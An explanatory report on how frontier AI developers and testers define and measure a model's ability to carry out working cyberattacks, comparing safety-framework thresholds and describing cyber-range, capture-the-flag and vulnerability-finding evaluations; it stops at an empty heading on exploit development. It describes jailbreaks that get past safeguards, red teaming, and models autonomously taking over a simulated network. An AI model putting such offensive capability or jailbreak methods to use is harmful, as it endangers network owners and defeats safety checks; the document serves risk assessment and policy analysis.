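# Cyber-weapons operability as a risk category for frontier AI models

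## What cyber weapons operability means

Frontier models are among the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. They read, write and debug software well, and people who break into computer systems need the same skills. AI developers, independent testers and governments therefore try to assess how much a given model would help an attacker, much as they do for chemical and biological weapons. Cyber weapons operability refers to whether a model's help is enough to produce a working cyberattack, rather than just knowledge about attacks. This is a working definition, since web and news searches turned up no public document that defines the exact phrase.

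Published documents use other names for roughly the same risk category. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, uses "advanced cyber threats". Its *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) describes these as cases where AI could make it easier to attack critical infrastructure. According to its *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), every member firm has now published a framework that treats them as a key risk. Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (2025), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, called its category "cyber offense". OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) does use the word "weapons", ruling out any use of the company's models to create "cyber, biological or nuclear weapons". xAI (2025), the developer of the Grok models, listed "cyber weapons" beside chemical,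 biological, radiological and nuclear ones. Six months later, xAI (2026) had renamed the category "Offensive Cybersecurity Risks" and no longer mentioned cyber in the matching passage about weapons.

All of these labels cover partial help as well as finished attacks. The closest parallel to the word "operability" comes from the military. According to C4ISRNET's *Pentagon’s weapon tester pushes for better assessments of offensive cyber tools*, the US Defense Department's test office judged the testing of tools for "offensive cyber operations" too rare and too lax for commanders to trust that the tools would work. A military can own such a tool for years without knowing whether it works, and an AI developer can similarly have a model that scores well on a security exam without knowing whether it would be useful in a real attack.

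### From knowledge to a working attack

Describing an attack means explaining how attacks of that type work, as textbooks often do. Finding a software vulnerability means locating a flaw in a particular program that an attacker could use. An exploit is the code or steps that use the flaw. To complete an intrusion, the attacker has to get into a real network, reach the machines that matter, stay unnoticed for long enough, and then achieve a goal such as stealing data or shutting a system down.

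People often blur these steps when they talk about AI. In June 2026 Senator Mark Warner told a Senate hearing that a tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He meant Mythos, an Anthropic model with restricted access, and he credited the information to the head of the National Security Agency. A US official then gave a narrower account, reported in *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Finley, 2026). The official said that Mythos had identified certain software vulnerabilities within hours, during a test that Anthropic ran with intelligence agencies, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. Operability is mostly about the difference between finding flaws, as the official described, and completing intrusions, as Warner described. The official spoke anonymously, and both the National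 Security Agency and Anthropic declined to comment, so the public record doesn't settle which description is right.

The later steps deserve separate attention mainly because attacks fail there. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Max Smeets on Barriers to Cyberweapons*, ETH Zurich researcher Max Smeets described how even state hackers fail. They may never get into their target network. If they do, defenders may spot them early, they may botch the destructive part, or someone may uncover the servers they operate from. An exploit might give attackers access without administrator rights, and then they need another way to gain control. Smeets breaks a military cyber force down into people, exploits, tools, infrastructure and organization. He puts people first and thinks exploits are perhaps the least important, because most operations rely on flaws that are already public.

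How hard it is to make an attack work also depends on the attacker's goal. Smeets compares stealing a handbag from any parked car on a dark street with stealing one from a particular moving car at two in the afternoon. The loot is the same, but the second job takes planning, surveillance and timing. He thinks someone who has taken a single hacking course could manage an untargeted attack, while causing a specific effect on a specific target at a set time is hard even for governments. So a claim that a model can produce a working attack is hard to interpret unless it includes the target and the intended effect.

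Attacks with many steps are also harder to complete. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), used two cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for testing attacks. The attack on the simulated corporate network has 32 steps and the one on an industrial control system has seven, and each requires a model to combine quite different skills. A model that succeeded at each of 32 steps 95% of the time, with no retries, would complete the whole attack only about 19% of the time. Real AI agents can retry, so the number of steps lowers their success rate by less than this, but competence at single steps is still weak evidence that a model can complete the whole attack.

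The gap between knowledge and harm is in one respect narrower for cyber weapons than for other weapons. Someone who gets excellent laboratory advice from a model still has to obtain the materials and do the experiments. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that whole cyber operations take place online, without that physical barrier. A model acting as an agent can run commands and react to the results, so it can carry out steps that it would otherwise only describe.

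In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Sulmeyer (2026) argues that cyber operations have rarely had broad and lasting effects, partly because it is hard to predict what an attack will do and because experts who can run sophisticated attacks at scale are scarce. He expects AI to mostly relieve the shortage of experts, and he expects this to matter a great deal. If Smeets is right that people are the most important factor, AI would ease the tightest constraint. The other constraints would not necessarily disappear, and Sulmeyer expects AI to affect them unequally.

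The earlier steps can still contribute to harm. WannaCry and NotPetya, two malware outbreaks that did damage worldwide in 2017, both depended on an exploit leaked from US intelligence, and Smeets accepts that they would probably have spread much less without it. Attackers can also develop an exploit from a public report of a software vulnerability or from the fix for it. Anthropic gives this as a reason for blocking automatic exploit generation in Claude Fable 5, its widely available model, while allowing much ordinary searching for flaws. The company also tries to block searches for very complex flaws that other widely available models would miss. Finding a flaw counts toward operability to the extent that it reduces the work needed to produce a working attack, and finding a rare flaw in very common software can be most of that work.

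### Why people dispute the term "cyber weapon"

Stuxnet, the usual example of a cyber weapon, is malicious software that sabotaged a uranium enrichment plant in Iran. *Cyber Weapons and Artificial Intelligence* (Reinhold and Reuter, 2022) attributes it to the United States and Israel and describes how it covertly changed settings in the plant's control system. According to Smeets, its makers rebuilt part of the plant with real centrifuges to test the code. Copies later infected computers across the world and cost their owners money to clean up, but the destructive code did not activate on those computers. Unlike a missile, which damages whatever it hits, Stuxnet could do its intended damage only to the kind of equipment its makers had studied.

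In *A Matter of Time*, Smeets argued that the ability of cyberweapons to cause harm is temporary in a way that sets them apart from other weapons. According to Smeets, how long a cyberweapon lasts depends on the flaw, the access and the payload (the part that does the damage), as well as on the attacker and the defender. *Options for Persistence of Cyberweapons* describes how a cyberweapon stops working. Someone notices the attack, analysts take the tool apart to find the flaw, and the software's maker usually writes a patch, which can take days or weeks.

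The decay is slower than this suggests, because many organizations install patches late, and an attacker can exploit a flaw for years after the software's maker has fixed it. *Cyber Weapons as Components of Weapon Systems*, by Baiardi and Sammartino, also argues that critics of the term "cyber weapon" look at one piece of malicious software in isolation, when its owner usually has an infrastructure for coordinating and updating the parts. On this view, the weapon is the whole system, including fragile components that can be replaced. Both positions seem compatible with the evidence, but the second is more worrying for AI, since a model that can rewrite a tool as defenders catch up would do some of that infrastructure's work.

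Attackers and security professionals use many of the same tools. Security professionals break into systems with the owner's permission, and their work includes writing exploits and trying to evade detection, so inspecting a tool alone can't show whether its user is an attacker. Reinhold and Reuter (2021) found that existing ways of deciding what counts as a cyber weapon either rest on assumptions about the adversary or apply only after someone has used the tool. They proposed measuring features of the software itself before use. Testers of AI models also want to identify the risk in advance, but their task is harder in one way, because an analyst can list the functions of a piece of malicious software, while a general-purpose model can produce many different tools on request.

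People have since extended the word "weapon" from tools to AI models. Booz Allen's *Cyber Weapon Index* scores models on what they can "actually execute and create". Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, made fun of the name but liked the benchmark's simplicity. He also argued, more seriously, that opportunistic criminals don't seem to need new software vulnerabilities, because they still make a living from flaws that are years old. "Weapon" suggests something exotic and purpose-built, but much real harm comes from attacks that are neither. The working definition avoids most of the dispute by referring to a cyberattack that works, whatever tools it uses.

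### Dual use and uplift

A capability is dual use when it is useful to both attackers and defenders. For example, an engineer might ask a model to scan her company's code for vulnerabilities so that she can fix them. An intruder who has stolen the code could make the same request and get the same list, which would be a starting point for an attack. Anthropic uses code scanning as an example of this problem, and says that for riskier work, such as writing exploits, the legitimate and harmful cases differ in who is doing it and under what authorization. A model usually can't verify either. Blocking every such request would take a useful tool away from the people who repair software.

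Partly for that reason, assessments look at uplift, meaning what a model adds to what an attacker could already do with other available tools. The same capability can provide different uplift at different times. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a famous software vulnerability from December 2021. A model that could have found it that month would have given an attacker a lot of uplift, because the example assumes no other tool could find it then. A model that finds it today adds nothing, because every scanner already detects it.

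Uplift matters in arguments over restrictions. In June 2026, more than 100 cybersecurity experts and industry leaders objected to US government limits on Anthropic's newest models. They wrote that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding flaws and turning them into weapons but "not uniquely good" at it, the Associated Press reported. Someone could accept this claim about uplift and still think the models dangerous. The measure also has a weakness, because if each new model is only slightly better than its rivals, its uplift over them looks small every time, even as the total help available to attackers keeps growing.

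### Capability and safeguards

Every assessment has to measure both what the model can do without safeguards and what a user can get from it with safeguards in place. Safeguards are measures to stop a model from giving harmful help. They include training the model to refuse, monitoring its use, limiting who has access, and running safety classifiers, separate AI systems that check requests and outputs and block those they classify as harmful. The Frontier Model Forum reports that developers often test a model before adding safeguards to learn its maximum cyber ability, again afterwards to see how far the safeguards reduce it, and once more close to release.

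Testers turn the safeguards off because refusal training changes how a model behaves but leaves its underlying abilities in place. Ordinary customers never use the model in that state, but further training can undo the refusals, and so can a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Some jailbreaks unblock one narrow task, while a universal jailbreak unblocks a wide range of harmful behaviors and brings a user much closer to what testers see with the safeguards off.

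Developers compare the safeguards-off result with a capability threshold, a level of ability set in advance at which they must add safeguards or limit release. They test the safeguards through red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail or misbehave. One success proves that the safeguards can be bypassed, but repeated failures show only that these testers did not find a way with the time and skill they had.

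The two questions are easy to confuse because writers use "vulnerability" in answering both. The flaws that Mythos found in government systems were software vulnerabilities. But when the think tank CNAS (2026) wrote that the severity of "the vulnerability" in Fable 5 was contested, it meant a jailbreak, and xAI similarly lists "vulnerability to jailbreaks" among the behaviors it measures. It is clearer to call a flaw in a program a "software vulnerability" and a flaw in a model's defenses a "jailbreak" or "safeguard weakness". A software maker fixes a flaw by patching its program, while an AI developer has to retrain the model, adjust a classifier or restrict access.

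## How developers define the threshold for dangerous cyber capability

Large AI developers set their cyber thresholds in published safety frameworks, which are company policies for handling severe risks from their models. A threshold is usually only a sentence or two long. In it, the developer specifies or leaves open who the attacker is, what the model must be able to do, how much it must add to what the attacker already had, and how much harm must be at stake. Developers differ enough on these points that the same model could cross one company's threshold but not another's.

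### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for cybersecurity, High and Critical. A model is High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It could do this by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", which roughly means systems secured with some care, or by automating both the discovery and the exploitation of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities". The framework introduces these two ways with the word "including", so other ways of removing a bottleneck might also count.

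A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that, with access to tools, it can find and build working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels" for many hardened, critical systems in real use, with no human intervention. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about, so there is no patch. The second is that, given only a goal, the model can devise a novel strategy for attacking a hardened target and carry out the whole attack.

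OpenAI expects models at its High level to lead to more of the attacks that already happen, perhaps enough to upset the balance between attackers and defenders, so it requires safeguards before release. At the Critical level, it expects unprecedented attacks, such as a lone actor hacking military or industrial systems, so it requires safeguards during development too.

OpenAI tracks a risk in this way only if it could cause severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The harm must also be "net new", meaning the attacker couldn't have achieved it at that scale or cost using existing tools without frontier AI. OpenAI gives 2021 as an example of a baseline date.

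OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote later to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, has three tiers for cyber offense. Tiers 2 and 3 closely follow the High and Critical levels in the *Preparedness Framework*. However, severe harm now starts at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, and that dollar figure is at least a hundred times lower than the earlier one. OpenAI warns that the two documents may define catastrophe differently because they serve different purposes. Still, if the company had derived its capability thresholds from a harm figure, they would probably differ too. It probably described abilities that looked dangerous and judged them serious enough under either definition.

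OpenAI has also paraphrased both levels for general readers, and the paraphrases don't quite match the definitions. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025), a High model can either develop working zero-day exploits that attack "well-defended systems" remotely, or "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites. The exploit criterion sounds harder to meet than the original, which doesn't mention zero-days or remote attacks, but the intrusion criterion sounds easier, since a model can assist with an operation without automating it. In OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a Critical model works "without a person guiding each step", which is looser than the definition's requirement of no human intervention.

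These differences matter because OpenAI now has to apply the Critical definition to real models. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a then unreleased model. By September 1 it had concluded that Astra met the threshold, the first of its models to do so. It relied on benchmarks and on expert-led tests, in which Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and built working exploits from them.

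That evidence fits the condition about exploits. OpenAI described no case of Astra carrying out a novel attack against an organization's network from start to finish, so the company doesn't seem to have relied on the condition about whole attacks. It also didn't explain how it extrapolated from a browser and an operating system to "many" critical systems, or to exploits of every severity. The extrapolation may be reasonable, because browsers and operating systems are among the most carefully defended software. But another company could have read the same condition and waited for more evidence.

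### How other developers word their thresholds

The Frontier Model Forum collected its members' cyber thresholds in January 2026. It included only those that reflect a consensus among members, so members' own frameworks may contain others. The table breaks down the wording from that collection, with OpenAI's two levels for comparison. "Not stated" means the threshold itself doesn't specify the item.

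| Threshold | Assumed attacker | What the model must enable | How much it must add | Baseline | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Not stated | Whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or finding and exploiting relevant flaws | Removes bottlenecks to scale | "Existing" bottlenecks | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars (for the whole framework) |
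| OpenAI, Critical | Not stated | Zero-day exploits for many hardened critical systems, or novel attacks on hardened targets | Does the work itself | Not stated | As for High |
| Google DeepMind, cyber uplift level 1 | Not stated | "High impact" attacks | "Sufficient uplift" | Not stated | Additional expected harm at "severe scale" |
| Amazon | Moderately skilled, with about undergraduate knowledge of offensive cyber | Finding new, high-value flaws and automating their exploitation | "Material uplift" | Other public research or tools | Not stated |
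| Anthropic | Not stated | Sophisticated, destructive attacks | "Significantly enhance or automate" | Not stated | "Destructive" |
| Meta, Cyber 1 | Not stated | Complete compromise of a well-protected, corporate-scale environment | Automates it | Not stated | Not stated |
| Meta, Cyber 2 | Not stated | Finding and reliably exploiting critical zero-days in popular, well-secured software | Automates it | Before defenders can find and patch the flaws | Not stated |
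| Microsoft, High | Low to medium skill | Creating and conducting attacks, including on critical infrastructure | "Meaningful uplift" | Not stated | "Highly disruptive or destructive" |
| Microsoft, Critical | Low skill, or expert with ample resources | Exploiting major flaws (low skill), or novel strategies against hardened targets (expert) | "Meaningful uplift" (low skill) | Not stated | Not stated |

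Amazon describes the attacker most clearly, so a tester could recruit people who studied offensive security as undergraduates and measure how much the model helps them. Most other thresholds don't specify an attacker, and developers who do specify one tend to mean beginners. The Frontier Model Forum notes that frameworks generally contain little about highly skilled, well-resourced groups, although these may be able to do the most harm. It suggests that such groups might gain less from the tools at first and might be more mindful of international norms.

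That focus on beginners is questionable. If Smeets is right that an operation needs far more than exploits, a beginner who gets excellent help from a model will often fail for some other reason. A group that lacks only enough experts might do more damage with less help. Microsoft is an exception because its Critical level includes expert attackers. However, its levels don't consistently build on one another. A model that helps a beginner exploit major flaws, but doesn't help with destructive attacks, seems to meet part of Critical without meeting High.

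Amazon also gives the clearest baseline, but that baseline moves. The company compares its model with other publicly available research or tools, which on a natural reading now include other companies' AI models. A series of small improvements over rivals might therefore never count as "material uplift". In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) find that several developers measure risk relative to competitors, and argue that this could let standards weaken across the industry. A fixed baseline avoids this problem. OpenAI's biological and chemical threshold uses one, comparing the model's help with the tools available in 2021, but its cyber threshold doesn't include that comparison.

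Meta defines its thresholds by outcomes rather than abilities. Cyber 1 requires the automated compromise of a whole corporate-scale environment that is well protected, for example by fully patched software and logins that require more than a password. A tester could build such an environment and check whether a model can compromise it. Cyber 3 concerns widespread economic damage from long-running fraud and scams. These schemes may not involve breaking into a computer, so a definition based on working cyberattacks could leave them out.

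A model reaches Google DeepMind's cyber uplift level 1 if its help adds expected harm at a severe scale. Expected harm is roughly the probability of each outcome multiplied by its size, but the threshold includes no figure for it. Because the threshold doesn't specify an attacker or task, a developer can't escape it on a technicality, for example when a model does something dangerous that nobody thought to list. However, outsiders can't tell from a model's abilities alone whether it has crossed the threshold, because they would also need the company's estimate of harm.

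Google DeepMind calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels. With version 3.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind (2025) said it had sharpened the definitions of these levels to identify the threats that need the strictest governance, and that it applies safeguards before a model reaches a level. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), released in April, added Tracked Capability Levels in certain domains. The newsletter analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomed the new levels but objected that the framework still relies on internal judgment, with little accountability to outsiders.

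### A model that finds flaws but cannot complete an intrusion

A hypothetical model might reliably find new vulnerabilities in widely used programs but be unable to write exploits for them or get through a defended network. Such a model would resemble Mythos as the US official described it.

This model clearly does not meet Meta's Cyber 1, which requires a complete compromise, or Cyber 2, which requires reliable exploitation. It meets neither of OpenAI's conditions for Critical. It also appears not to meet Amazon's threshold, which requires both finding flaws and automating their exploitation.

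It is less clear whether the model reaches OpenAI's High level. It doesn't match either of the two examples, but they are only examples. If a shortage of new flaws holds attackers back, a model that supplies them removes a bottleneck. Smeets would probably answer that the shortage doesn't hold them back, since most operations use flaws that are already public. The model more plausibly reaches High under OpenAI's December 2025 paraphrase, because a supply of unknown flaws could "meaningfully assist" someone else's complex intrusion.

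Anthropic's threshold is also open to interpretation. It covers a model that can "significantly enhance" sophisticated attacks, for example by discovering "novel zero-day exploit chains", which are sequences of exploits that together get an attacker further than any one of them would. Finding separate flaws is a large part of discovering a chain, but not all of it. Microsoft uses nearly the same example at its High level, where the help must amount to "meaningful uplift" for someone of low to medium skill. A list of raw flaws might be of little use to that person, though an expert could do a lot with it. Whether a model meets Google DeepMind's threshold depends on an estimate of harm, which can't be made from the model's abilities alone.

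A model that can also write working exploits, but still can't complete an intrusion, would meet Meta's Cyber 2 if it worked reliably and faster than defenders could patch. It would probably meet Amazon's threshold and OpenAI's High, though some doubt remains because "exploitation" might mean writing an exploit that works in a laboratory or using one against a real target. If the exploits worked against enough hardened systems and the model needed no human help, it would also meet OpenAI's condition for Critical that concerns exploits.

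So a model can reach Critical, OpenAI's top level, without being able to carry out a cyberattack from start to finish. This is defensible, because people can supply the missing steps and exploits of that quality are scarce, but a Critical rating doesn't by itself establish full operability. Meta's Cyber 1 comes closer to establishing it, and the condition in OpenAI's Critical level that concerns whole attacks comes closer still.

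### Why fixed lines are hard to hold

The Frontier Model Forum sees developers as sharing two core concerns, though they word them differently. One is a model that significantly helps people with limited expertise carry out sophisticated attacks. The other is a system that carries out whole attacks without human intervention, and could do so continuously and against many targets at once. Nearly every member also treats the discovery of zero-day exploits as a major marker of dangerous capability. The Forum based this account on discussions among experts from its member firms, so it is a good guide to how developers think but not an independent assessment of whether they are right.

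The Forum describes how a developer can turn a general worry into a specific threshold. The developer starts with the worst plausible outcomes, such as an attack on critical infrastructure, and looks at precedents like NotPetya. It then writes a scenario with an attacker, a flaw, a technique and an estimated impact, and follows the attack stage by stage to find where attackers usually get stuck and where a model would help most. OpenAI uses this idea in its threshold, which refers to "existing bottlenecks." Because these bottlenecks change, the Forum advises developers to keep updating their scenarios as they learn how attackers are using AI.

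A developer also has to choose what to measure, and the Forum compares four options:

- Training compute, the amount of computation used to build the model, is the easiest to measure. But more compute doesn't always mean more risk.
- Risk itself, expressed as likelihood or severity, is what everyone actually cares about. It is also very hard to estimate for events that haven't happened.
- Outcomes, such as Meta's compromised corporate network, connect the model directly to harm. Writing comprehensive and realistic scenarios for them is difficult.
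- Capabilities are a compromise, and the most common choice for cyber. They track risk better than compute does and are easier to measure than risk.

The Forum suggests that developers might first use compute as a filter, then compare the new model with a reference model to see whether the new one is materially more capable.

Cyber thresholds are also hard to set because what they measure keeps changing. Defenders patch old flaws while new ones appear, and the Forum points out that an advanced capability today may become ordinary defensive practice later. The meanings of terms like "hardened" and "well-protected" change too. The Forum reports little consensus on what counts as a security "best practice", and if defenders start using AI to fix their software, a target considered hardened in 2025 may seem poorly protected a few years later. A model with unchanged abilities could then fall below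 a threshold it once met.

The same capabilities can help defenders, which makes a threshold harder to set, and some frameworks take that help into account. The Forum also leaves open how to count help that is spread across many people. A model might give thousands of beginners a little help each, which could overwhelm defenders, or it might let one group carry out one very large attack. A threshold that considers one attacker at a time could miss the first case.

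OpenAI's framework has aged quickly. In April 2025 the company wrote that its most advanced models, even without safeguards, weren't yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas like cybersecurity. It first treated a model as High in February 2026 and rated Astra Critical that September, less than 17 months after publishing the definitions. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it would change the framework to better reflect what future models can do and the environments they run in. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described this as a rewrite already in progress. The two cyber levels have been useful for distinguishing Astra from its predecessors, but the framework has no level above Critical to distinguish Astra from later models.

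### The objection that the thresholds carry no numbers

Terms like "material", "meaningful" and "significant" uplift appear throughout these frameworks, and no developer in the Forum's collection gives a figure for any of them. Two companies could get the same results from testing the same model and disagree about whether the uplift was material without either breaking its own rules.

Stelling and colleagues, at the research group SaferAI, scored 12 developers' frameworks against 65 criteria they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. Every developer scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and the researchers found that thresholds often rely on subjective words like "severe" or "acceptable". They conclude that such vague commitments make it hard to predict what a company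 will do, or to tell afterwards whether it did what it promised.

Stelling and colleagues scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and they acknowledge that scoring involved subjective judgment. They also suggest that low scores may be natural in a field this young, because the industries they drew on have had decades of practice. But a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so inexperience can't fully explain the low scores.

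They also criticize the thresholds for lacking any measurable condition, "quantitative or qualitative". Meta's Cyber 1 does fairly well by that standard without any figures, because a tester can check whether software is fully patched. OpenAI's framework gives figures for deaths and economic damage but doesn't specify how many systems count as "many". A number helps only if it applies to what testers measure. Stelling and colleagues would go further and have developers state the maximum risk they accept as a probability and a severity.

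Developers have several reasons for defining thresholds qualitatively. The Frontier Model Forum argues that estimates of future risk are too complex and uncertain to support reliable risk thresholds. It also advises developers to weigh many tests together, because a single result is unlikely to settle whether a model has crossed a threshold, but it concedes that nobody yet knows which combination of evidence is enough. OpenAI similarly bases its decisions on "a holistic judgment" of all the evidence. It treats any one measurement of a model's ability as a lower bound, because people may later find ways to improve the same model's performance.

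Benchmark scores support the developers here. OpenAI reported that scores on one type of security challenge rose from 27% for a model released in August 2025 to 76% for one released that November. By September 2026, Astra had a perfect score on a benchmark for developing exploits, and OpenAI built a newer version of the benchmark because it suspected that the model had seen the old material in training. A score on either test written into a company's framework in mid-2025 would have been out of date within months, and it might never have corresponded to a particular amount of harm.

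This is a good argument against permanent test scores, but a weaker one against more precise thresholds. A developer could publish a provisional figure for each model before testing begins and explain any later change. The Forum accepts part of the criticism, writing that the ambiguity of "significant" leaves developers to exercise judgment and may make it difficult to compare them, and that a shared definition might be useful.

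Developers also have a legal incentive to keep thresholds vague. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, according to Stelling and colleagues, although what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. A company that commits to a precise threshold takes on more legal risk than one that promises to act on "meaningful" uplift. No developer gives this as a reason for vague wording, and there are also real scientific difficulties in defining a precise threshold.

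OpenAI has partly made up for the lack of precision by treating models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule out that they had, even without direct evidence, as it did with Astra in August. Under this rule, an imprecise threshold can make a company more cautious, because a vague possibility is hard to rule out. But the protection depends on who decides what has been ruled out. Under OpenAI's framework, the company's leadership decides, with advice from an internal safety group and oversight from a board committee.

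## How testers measure whether a model can carry out an attack

UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives the results of the institute's hardest cyber range test to date. GPT-6.2 Astra, an OpenAI model, took control of a simulated company network in all 12 attempts. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, did so in all 11 attempts that ran to completion, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The models had no human help, and the institute had disabled their cyber safeguards.

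Most tests of cyber ability are much less realistic than a cyber range. A tester can set a model a puzzle with a hidden answer, or ask it to find a software vulnerability or write an exploit for a known one. These tests are cheaper to run and easier to score, but each leaves out most of what an attacker has to do.

### The Zero Energy test

Zero Energy imitates the network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. The institute spent five months building it with SpecterOps, a US security firm, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a network with separate corporate, management and research parts. Its defenses include signed or encrypted internal traffic, a dedicated workstation for administrators, and protective software on the machines. In earlier ranges, the designers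 planted a weak route for the models to find, but they planted none in Zero Energy, so any route through it would be unintended.

Each model started on an attacker's machine that could reach the network but had no login credentials. Its only instruction was to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research part of the network. An attempt succeeded if the model recovered a particular secret belonging to the main administrator account there.

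According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in model usage, against 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The five hours in the headline refer to the fastest run, which cost about $50. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that some coverage compared this time with the five months spent building the test, though building a test and passing it are different tasks. The institute was more struck that both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which it had not seen in its earlier ranges.

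Twelve successes in 12 attempts is strong evidence that the model usually succeeds against this network, because a model with a true success rate of 78% would have only about a 5% chance of succeeding in all 12. The result is much weaker evidence about company networks in general, because the model attacked the same network each time.

A mistake in the network's configuration also let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer machines. They still had no credentials, but they started much like an intruder who already has a foothold. The result is therefore good evidence that the Astra models can get from a foothold to full control, but not very good evidence that they could have gained the foothold. These runs can't show how the models would have done without the mistake, although it seems fair to object that real networks contain configuration mistakes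 too and that nobody planted this one. In the next version, the institute plans to run separate tests for models starting outside the network and models starting with a foothold.

The test's biggest omission is probably defenders. Zero Energy had automated protection but no security team, human or AI, to notice and respond to an intrusion. Fifteen hours is a long time to go unnoticed, and Smeets lists early detection as a common reason state hackers fail. The test therefore didn't measure whether a model could hide, keep its access or do damage on a network that defenders are watching.

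The effects of other simplifications are harder to judge. The network was small and had no cloud services or real users, which meant fewer ways in but also less to search through. The institute turned off one Windows security feature because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the machines' patches dated from before September 2026. But the models had no internet access, and better tools, a larger budget or a human guide could have improved their results. Thesis9 reports that the institute wants people to read the results as "a floor, not a ceiling". This is reasonable for the models' ability, but a perfect score on a network that nobody was monitoring doesn't establish a minimum success rate against one that is monitored.

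The institute says the results support OpenAI's rating of both Astra models as Critical, the company's top level for cyber capability. The results bear on the rating's condition that a model can devise and carry out novel attacks from start to finish. OpenAI's August and September announcements had offered little evidence that the models met this condition. Zero Energy tests autonomy rather than uplift, because the institute did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

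### Capture-the-flag puzzles

In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model gets access to a target system and has to exploit a weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the "flag". The model succeeds if it returns the right text, so the challenges are easy to score, and testers can run hundreds of them.

UK AISI sorts its puzzles into four levels, from "technical non-expert" to "expert". According to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, no model could complete an expert-level puzzle before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed them 73% of the time.

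The existence of a flag is a large hint, because it implies that the system has a weakness that someone expects to be exploitable. Real attackers don't know this about their targets, and may spend weeks on one that has no usable flaw. The puzzles, even the expert ones, also test particular skills in isolation.

A high average can also hide an uneven set of skills. Irregular, a testing lab that works with OpenAI and Anthropic, gave GPT-6 Astra a series of single-skill challenges. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model averaged 100% on simulated network attacks and 100% on finding and exploiting flaws, up from 94% and 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On evasion it scored 52%, almost unchanged from the older model's 51%. If these challenges are a good guide, the models have improved least at evasion, the skill that Zero Energy would have tested if it had included a security team.

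### Finding software vulnerabilities

In this kind of test, the model gets a program, as readable source code or in the compiled form that computers run, and has to find a flaw in it. If testers planted the flaw, they know the right answer. With real software, they can check whatever the model reports, but nobody has a complete list of the software's flaws.

Booz Allen's Cyber Weapon Index averages two scores, the Vulnerability Research Score for finding flaws and the Kill Chain Attainment Score for carrying out an attack. For the first score, models examined two compiled programs without their source code, according to Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026). One was small and had a planted flaw, and the other was a large software library with a real flaw that nobody had seen before.

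American and Chinese models alike scored near the maximum on the planted flaw. Nine frontier models scored zero on the genuine one. One leading model examined the right component and then dismissed it as safe. Only Anthropic's most advanced models identified the flaw, and only Claude Mythos 5 understood it well enough to exploit it. The test included just one genuine flaw, so luck could have strongly affected a model's result. Still, the size of the gap suggests that planted flaws are a poor guide to how models handle genuine ones, perhaps because people tend to plant flaws that are easy to recognize. The ranking is also a little puzzling, since eight of the 18 models have a vulnerability score of zero despite the near-maximum results on the easier program.

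Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the public evidence on Mythos Preview. The research group found no benchmark for finding flaws in source code on which leading models still had room to improve, so it looked at public records instead. Across 21 notable organizations, the number of newly recorded flaws of high or critical severity was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. The rise coincided with Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave selected companies access to the model.

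The program came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so the large apparent jump in ability may partly reflect more searching. curl, a heavily audited code library, provides a better comparison because its maintainers had reportedly already run several AI scanners on it. Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the earlier tools. But curl may have had few flaws left, in which case even a much better model would have found little.

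Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview may be comparable to an elite security researcher at finding flaws, but that earlier models were already very good at it. It thinks the model improved more at avoiding false alarms and judging which flaws are serious. That could still matter a great deal, because people have to check what a model reports, which takes up much of their time.

### Exploit development

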